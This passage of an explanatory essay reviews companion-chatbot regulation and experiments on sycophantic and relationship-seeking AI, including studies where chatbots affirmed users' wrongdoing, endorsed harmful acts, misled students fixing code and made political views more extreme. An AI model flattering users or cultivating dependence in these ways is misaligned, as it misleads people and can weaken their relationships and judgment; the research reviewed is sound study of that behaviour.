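New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, also requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but its reminders that the companion isn't human go to adults as well as children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a duty to intervene when users showed signs of dependence.

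An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law deals mainly with deception, crises and sexual content, so a company can comply and still train its chatbot to maximize return visits.

The break reminders may rarely appear. Someone who used a chatbot in many short visits, as the Danish teenagers used social media, could spend four hours a day with it without reaching three hours in one conversation. When a reminder does appear, the user can carry on immediately.

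No published study seems to have measured whether any of these laws changed how much people use companion chatbots. From July 2027, California will require operators to report their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how long people spend talking to the chatbots, so those reports won't show whether the law changed use.

A related worry is that children who lose social media will turn to AI companions, and Australia provides a little evidence on this. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots or companions three months after the age limit took effect. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more teenagers thought their time with AI companions had decreased than thought it had increased. But most of these children had kept their social media, so few had lost social media time that AI companions could replace.

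### How long the first rule took

Governments have reacted faster to each new product, though the starting dates are rough and the examples come from different countries.

| Product | Widespread use | Early binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Early 1920s, when they became the leading tobacco product in the United States | Health warning on American packs, 1966 | About 45 years |
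| Social media | About 2011, when half of American adults used it | European duties for the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, 2023; Australian age limit, 2025 | 12 to 14 years |
| Companion chatbots | About 2023, after the releases of Character.AI and ChatGPT | New York's reminders and crisis protocols, November 2025 | Almost 3 years |

The cigarette warning took longer partly because evidence of harm came late. Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, and the warning came 16 years later, only two years after the Surgeon General's report. Legislators acted sooner after chatbots spread, but on much thinner evidence of harm.

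A first rule may also do very little. The 1966 cigarette warning was a single mild sentence on the side of the pack, and the measures with the largest estimated effects, such as higher taxes, mostly came decades later. New York's reminder that an AI companion isn't human is more like that warning than a tax.

The cigarette figure also leaves out earlier laws. Between the 1890s and the early 1920s, about 15 American states banned the sale of cigarettes, mostly before smoking them was common. Smoking spread anyway, especially during the First World War, and by 1927 the states had repealed all of these bans. Their failure fits Graham's claim that customs must change first. Australia's age limit starts with more public support than those bans had, but if most children are still on the platforms in a few years, parents may stop believing it can work.

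## Experiments on whether people prefer and notice sycophantic AI

New York and California now require companion chatbots to remind some users that they are talking to an AI. These reminders could protect people from flattery if people believe the flattery only because they forget it comes from a machine. Researchers have tested this idea, along with whether people notice when a chatbot is flattering them and whether they still want a flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives.

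### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did.

That figure combines results from three sets of text. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was apparently about 48 percentage points higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, and the models endorsed 47%. The 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and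 47, so it depends partly on how much bad behavior the researchers chose to include.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated their behavior as justified and the other did not.

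In the live chats, the flattering version raised people's belief that they were in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. It lowered their willingness to apologize or make amends by half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice.

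People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. This works against individual correction, because people thought better of the advice that left them less willing to make amends.

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of criticism. The experiments also had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologize or criticism made them more willing.

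### Why labels and a neutral tone did not help

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who thought the adviser was human trusted it more and were more willing to go back to it. But the flattery changed people's view of the dispute by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. In the other experiment, some replies were warm and humanlike and others flat and machinelike, and this made no clear difference to people's judgments either.

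Labels and tone affect what people think of the adviser, but much of the influence may come from what the advice leaves out. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and a reader who hears only their own side of a quarrel has fewer reasons to apologize, whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. An AI label may not make people suspicious either. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair," and flattery had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective.

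A more explicit warning might work better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot and intention to return | Belief in being right and willingness to make amends |
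|---|---|---|
| It is an AI, not a human | No clear change | No clear change |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | Lower by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations | No clear change |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | Lower by 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations | No clear change |

The stronger banners told users what to notice, and one also named a harm it could cause. They made people slightly less keen to return but left them about as sure that they had been right. The results do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The banners also did not change how understood people felt, which may be why the advice still influenced them.

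In theory, awareness should help more than this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly logical users and finds that they can still become confident in a false belief by talking to a flattering chatbot. This happened much less often, but still happened, when the users suspected flattery. Unlike these simulated users, who allow for flattery in every reply, a real person has to remember to do so while upset about a quarrel.

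### Three weeks of feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The researchers compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They built the neutral chatbot by using a second AI step to remove any affirming language from an ordinary model's replies.

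In Study 1, 228 people said what kind of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They wanted care and reassurance much more from people close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more cared for and reassured than those who got the neutral one, but did not rate its information as clearly better. The sycophantic chatbot therefore provided the kind of support that people in Study 1 wanted mainly from those close to them.

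In Study 3, 592 people thought of someone they would normally turn to about their problem. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than those who had used the neutral one (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

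In Study 4, researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. They asked everyone with a chatbot to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

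People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbots, but the feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. This happened even though the chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. By the end of the three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. However, people did not feel any better after later conversations than after earlier ones, and a month-long experiment found that the appeal of companion AI can fade.

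They were also less satisfied with their real social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people, but they seem to have judged those people against a more flattering standard. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

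The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The study also compared two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without a chatbot. Several other outcomes did not differ clearly between the groups, including how well people felt others understood them and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

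If the effect is real, few users would notice it. By the same rough calculation as for Facebook, a user would have to compare about 200 days with the chatbot to about 200 days without it to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The user would also have to suspect the chatbot even though each conversation had felt helpful. The study can't show whether people would have given up the chatbot on their own, because the researchers set the schedule and paid a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions.

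### A choice after three turns

In Study 5 by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants each described a personal problem and discussed it for three turns with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, which were unlabeled and appeared in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance.

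People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

But 45.4%, or 227 people, preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, which is a large market for a company that wants to sell a franker one. The other 273 had little chance to learn from experience, because people can feel understood within three turns but can't yet tell whether the advice was good. Nobody told participants what the three-week study had found about social satisfaction, so the experiment shows what people want before they have noticed any harm. Some might choose differently after three weeks or after reading the results, though the warning banners suggest that information alone would change only a few people's choices.

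Making a chatbot more flattering does not always make people rate it more highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave people one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with it, and in a second, 198 people got feedback on their emails. On a standard test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, a version told to put accuracy first 54.8%, and a strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one.

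Other experiments suggest that people like a moderate amount of affirmation. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people recognized more sycophancy as the replies became more flattering, but their trust did not keep rising and seems to have been highest at a moderate level. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people thought a chatbot was less useful and enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. It also found weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

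Companies therefore have a reason to avoid extreme flattery, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after it proved too flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. But the ratings in Naveed and Fain's studies give companies little reason to reduce sycophancy below its current level. Market pressure may limit extreme flattery without changing chatbots that agree with most of what their users say.

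### Flattery that people can see

People often notice praise. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two praised the user and two kept a neutral tone. One of each pair adopted the user's opinion, while the other kept giving both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
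|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found a chatbot less authentic when it both praised and agreed with them, so they trusted it less. Many users were skeptical of it, including one who compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a chatbot that agreed without praise seemed more authentic than one that gave both sides. One user thought the chatbot had agreed with them because their arguments were good.

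So people resisted the compliments more than the agreement. A company could make its product more trusted by removing the compliments and keeping the agreement, much as advertisers moved from banners to sponsored posts.

People also lose trust in a chatbot when they can catch it agreeing with something false. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a sycophantic model that endorsed factual errors. Those users relied on the model in only 58% of cases, and their stated trust in it fell, while trust rose in the comparison group. This result may not apply to personal advice, which rarely contains an error that people can look up.

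### Misled without noticing

People may fail to notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots directly. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result not clearly better than doing nothing.

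Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When asked afterwards whether the chatbots had differed, only seven students (29%) described a difference related to sycophancy. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none.

Many students who noticed a difference in the answers attributed it to their own questions. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. People can therefore notice a poor result and still blame themselves instead of the product. The study was small, and the researchers had designed one chatbot to endorse mistakes, so ordinary chatbots are probably less harmful. But the students used both chatbots on similar tasks within 90 minutes, a comparison ordinary users rarely get to make.

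People also overlook sycophancy in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effects. People considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although the researchers had told both chatbots which side to take.

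*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment, which separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supported or opposed people's views with facts, while others only validated or disagreed with them. The one-sided facts contributed most to making views more extreme, and validation contributed most to people's enjoyment of the conversation. Someone who learned to distrust compliments would therefore still be susceptible to one-sided facts. However, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

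### Advice that helps despite the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that people can cope with ordinary levels of sycophancy. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

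An ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62% of the points it raised supported the user's first inclination. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favor, their choices should have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

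The authors suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot usually gives six arguments for whatever the user favors and four against. A user who knows this will treat six against four as neutral and five against five as a warning. But if the company changes the mix to eight against two, a user who still expects six against four will mistake the extra flattery for real support. The results fit this account, because a more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people's choices together, though it did not leave those choices measurably further apart than the choices of people who decided alone.

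This kind of correction is easy to miss because people can do it without complaining about flattery or using the chatbot less. It may improve with practice. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than less frequent users. In the study by Bo and colleagues, sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, although they were no better at noticing it. Frequent users may differ in other ways, so neither result proves that experience was the cause.

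The findings are less reassuring for personal disputes. Even slanted advice about taxes or investments can be informative, because a chatbot has information on those subjects that the user lacks, but its only information about a quarrel is what the user has told it. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study could also earn money for good decisions in many of the tasks, while someone who asks a chatbot about a fight with their sister may mostly want comfort.

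### Users who prompt against it

Some people notice sycophancy and act on it on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or putting the same question to a rival model.

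They then tried to get franker answers. Some wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, while others learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. One user asked for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of asking whether bananas had made them ill. Others moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One had learned to skip the compliments, the way web users learned to ignore banner ads, which saves time but doesn't correct one-sided content.

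These users had noticed the flattery, traced it to the product, wanted less of it and acted. We can't tell from the posts how common such users are, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, and their counts come from rough word matching. About 8% of the discussions concerned instructions to reduce sycophancy. Positive feelings about affirming replies were about as common as negative ones (roughly 10% and 9%). Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said the affirmation had helped them, and they may not want to correct anything.

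It is also unclear how well users' own instructions work. One student interviewed by Bo and colleagues told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation and found that it made no difference. Naveed and Fain got better results with detailed hidden instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, their accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

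But people enjoyed that version less. A user who writes such an instruction while calm may not welcome the chatbot's answers after an argument. An instruction is a weak commitment device, because the user can delete it in seconds or open another chatbot that doesn't have it. None of these studies measured how long users kept their instructions.

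## Experiments on repeated use of companion AI, and on giving AI up

Someone who never notices that a chatbot is flattering them might still get bored and use it less, as people seem to have done with FarmVille. They wouldn't need to trace any harm to the product first. But people can also feel driven to return to something they enjoy less and less, so fading enjoyment doesn't guarantee that they will leave.

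### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting." The two usually rise and fall together. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that they depend on different brain systems and that one can change without the other.

Some of that evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the usual signs of enjoying it, such as licking their lips. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats pursued food more eagerly but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

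Something similar can happen in people. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people, and that the change can last for years. This would explain why some people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even when they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much. But only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. If chatbots had a similar effect, the average across the whole population could look harmless even if a minority were harmed.

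### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's liking for relationship-seeking AI diverges from their wanting it. Such AI behaves as if it wants a bond with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings, or gradually disclosing more about itself. The trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers paid them £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, and about 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final week's last session.

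The researchers wanted chatbots that differed in warmth and in little else. While a language model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers, called activations. From thousands of pairs of warm and cool replies, the researchers trained a further list of numbers, v, called a steering vector. Adding v to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely. If h is the original list, the steered model uses

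h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. The trial used five versions of Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ running from −1 (coolest) through 0 (unchanged) to 1 (warmest).

The researchers steered the models rather than giving them a written instruction to be warm, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions changed a great deal, while the steered models hardly changed. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Memory made little difference to most results.

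After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. The warm versions led the cool ones by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or almost 4 over the month. People tired of the warm chatbots only slightly, and more than half of the narrowing came from their finding the cool ones more engaging. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

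The moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, was the most engaging, and very intense warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people can feel about robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found the newer ones more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as their own at λ = 0.28, so companies could still add warmth before most users objected.

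### Signs of wanting

Every Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Their agreement, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cool ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models.

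At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions also rated themselves more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. The difference was about 6 points out of 100, after adjusting for participants' answers at the start. In a separate study, people who had only one session with a warm or cool chatbot showed no clear difference of this kind a month later.

How warm a company makes its chatbot could therefore depend on what it measures. It would have less reason to add warmth if it relied on long-term ratings of how engaging the chatbot is than if it relied on ratings from a first session, but it would still have good reason to make the chatbot moderately warm if it relied on people's desire to come back.

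However, sadness at the end of the week is a weak measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they may have understood the question differently then. Robinson and Berridge also distinguish wanting from distress at going without. They accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction.

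The trial included one behavioral test, in which the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. They were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who left straight away. On average, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cool ones, partly because many who had used the coolest version also said goodbye.

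### Who wanted it more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues then drew two trend lines for each participant. One followed how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and the other followed their separation distress. The directions of the two lines gave four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 18.1% who both liked and wanted the chatbot less might have drifted away from it. The 23.0% who wanted it more but liked it less are the worrying group, and the researchers describe their pattern as a signal of dependency forming. This is far from a diagnosis of addiction, because the profiles record only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 and whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 would be in this group. The researchers checked separately how much the size of the changes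 mattered.

Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If these changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.411), but only 23.0% did. Liking and wanting therefore still tended to move together, and some people may be in the mixed groups because their answers varied by chance.

The comparison between warm and cool chatbots is more informative because people were assigned to them at random. Kirk and colleagues report that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, one extra person would develop the worrying pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cool ones. Most people who showed it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably also have shown it with a cool one.

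The effect was larger when people also discussed personal matters, as they might with a real companion. Talking about personal matters with a warm chatbot produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with debating policy with a cool one. But four weeks with a warm chatbot rather than a cool one had no measurable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The plausible range for the effect on emotional health was from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. The average user would therefore have had no clear harm to notice, even if a minority were harmed.

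### What the authors call non-causal

The paper's comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. The 1,506 people in the single-session study did come from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers call these comparisons non-causal.

After a month, 44% of people said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after one session, which suggests that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. The extra conversations may have made people more attached, or people who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday may be fonder of chatbots to begin with. This uncertainty doesn't affect the differences between warm and cool versions, because people were randomly assigned within each study.

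People who felt sadder about losing the chatbot were also more likely to want AI companionship later, but loneliness or a liking for technology could have influenced both answers.

### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in another

Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. The measure, which combined feeling connected, feeling understood, and thinking the AI was aware of their thoughts, fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood over three weeks, especially by a sycophantic chatbot.

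The two trials mostly agree on enjoyment. Neither trial found that people enjoyed a warm or flattering chatbot more over time. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood, but their other ratings stayed flat or fell.

The trials may disagree about feeling understood because their participants discussed different things. Half of Kirk's participants debated British policy with a chatbot that always argued in favor of the proposal, which gave them little reason to feel that it knew them. Everyone in Ibrahim's trial discussed personal choices. Kirk's participants also had about 20 conversations rather than 12, with a much smaller model than those behind the leading chatbots, so they may have noticed more repetition. They also answered once a week, while Ibrahim's participants answered after each conversation.

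A difference in flattery is a less convincing explanation, because Kirk's steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strongly cool setting to 88.6% at a strongly warm one, though both settings were slightly beyond the range used in the trial. If flattery were enough to make people feel increasingly understood over time, the warm chatbots should have had that effect too.

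A single trial could settle the matter by giving people the same chatbot and using the same questions to compare personal conversations with policy debates. For now, it seems that a chatbot can become duller to talk to without making users feel less understood, so they still have one reason to return.

### When the payments stopped

How people use a chatbot once nobody is paying them is more useful evidence than their stated plans. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). They contacted the participants again four weeks after the trial ended.

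Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had continued to use the app, while 40 (62%) of the games group had continued to play. At the time of the survey, six were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. So for ordinary recruits, the companion was much less habit-forming than the games.

Both groups received the same base pay of $110, the same bonuses for daily use and the same reminders, so these can't explain that gap. People may have been more likely to keep playing the games because there is a new puzzle each day and it takes only a few minutes. Participants had also agreed not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which may have made it harder for them to bond with it.

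But few of these people had a reason to resist Replika. They had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion, and most stopped using it when the study ended. This is closer to declining a product after a free trial than to breaking a habit. Continued use of the word games is also hard to interpret, since someone who still plays Wordle after four weeks may simply like it. The survey did not separate wanted use from unwanted use.

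The people most likely to get attached may also differ from the average participant. Those who most wanted company or support on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike. People who saw it as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But the Replika group as a whole did not differ from the word-game group in loneliness or social health.

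Guingrich and Graziano also review two earlier trials, with similarly mixed results. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and found that people liked it less and confided in it less over time. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, people who used chatbots every day for social and emotional conversations became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

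### Heavy use of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a larger trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or to talk to one of two kinds of ChatGPT voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

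People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that dependence rose significantly among the heaviest users.

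These results fit the idea that heavy use causes dependence, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which wouldn't account for a change like that. They first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so the starting score already includes any early effect of the chatbot.

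The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

People randomly assigned a deliberately engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for those assigned a neutral voice and 4.35 for those assigned text. The difference between the two voices was 36 seconds a day, or about 11%. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic.

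Most participants used the AI little more than the study required. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day and changed little over the four weeks, so there was no sign that the typical participant felt increasingly drawn to it. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours each night.

### Who would have quit

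Companies can see when ordinary users stop opening an app, but that decision is hard to observe in these trials because the schedule mostly fixed how much participants used the chatbot, even if their liking and wanting changed. Someone in Kirk's study who was bored by the second week could earn a bonus by continuing, and a participant who had grown fond of the chatbot couldn't choose to talk to it for three hours.

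OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people for an experiment with ChatGPT and offered $100 to those who finished, but only 981 did. Some who dropped out may have tired of ChatGPT and others of the questionnaires, so the dropout rate doesn't show how many wanted to stop using ChatGPT.

Records of unpaid use show what people do without an assigned schedule, but they have gaps too. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support from the chatbot, mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased for a small group. The analysis covered what people talked about but not how long they talked. It included only people who used the service on at least 14 days, so it would miss anyone who used it heavily for a week and then quit.

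*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of these, or a quarter, no longer used chatbots. The share of the original group who quit could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 743 had quit, to 72%, if all of them had. Quitting is therefore not rare, but the survey can't show whether it is typical.

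### Two weeks without AI

In deactivation studies, people instead give up the technology for a set period and are then free to start again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one such study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned about half to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. They paid $40 a week, so those who kept to the longer break earned $80.

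A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had followed the rules throughout.

This study mostly covered general use of ChatGPT rather than companion AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not clearly change.

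Some participants said the change came from asking other people for help, such as getting recipes from family members or discussing ideas with colleagues, when they would usually have asked ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned this directly, though about four in ten described better social contact. A similar share reported little or no change. A person who gives up ChatGPT on their own doesn't lose touch with anyone, unlike someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay.

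The effect on loneliness was small, and the result has some weaknesses. Participants knew they were taking a break, and those who hoped it would improve their social lives may have answered accordingly. The study gave the other group a one-day break to reduce this problem, but a 14-day break could still create stronger expectations. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because they had less money to gain. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results. OpenAI helped fund the payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

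### Whether they used AI less afterwards

Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had taken the long break reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time using AI than the others reported, and using it less intensively. If these reports were accurate, they kept up a sizable change after the payments stopped.

ChatGPT's records don't confirm it. Of those who answered, 326 shared their usage data. Those in the 14-day group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the study than in the two weeks before it, or about five fewer minutes a day. But the changes in minutes, messages and sessions did not differ clearly between the 14-day and one-day groups. Something that affected both groups, such as the start of summer, could have caused the decline.

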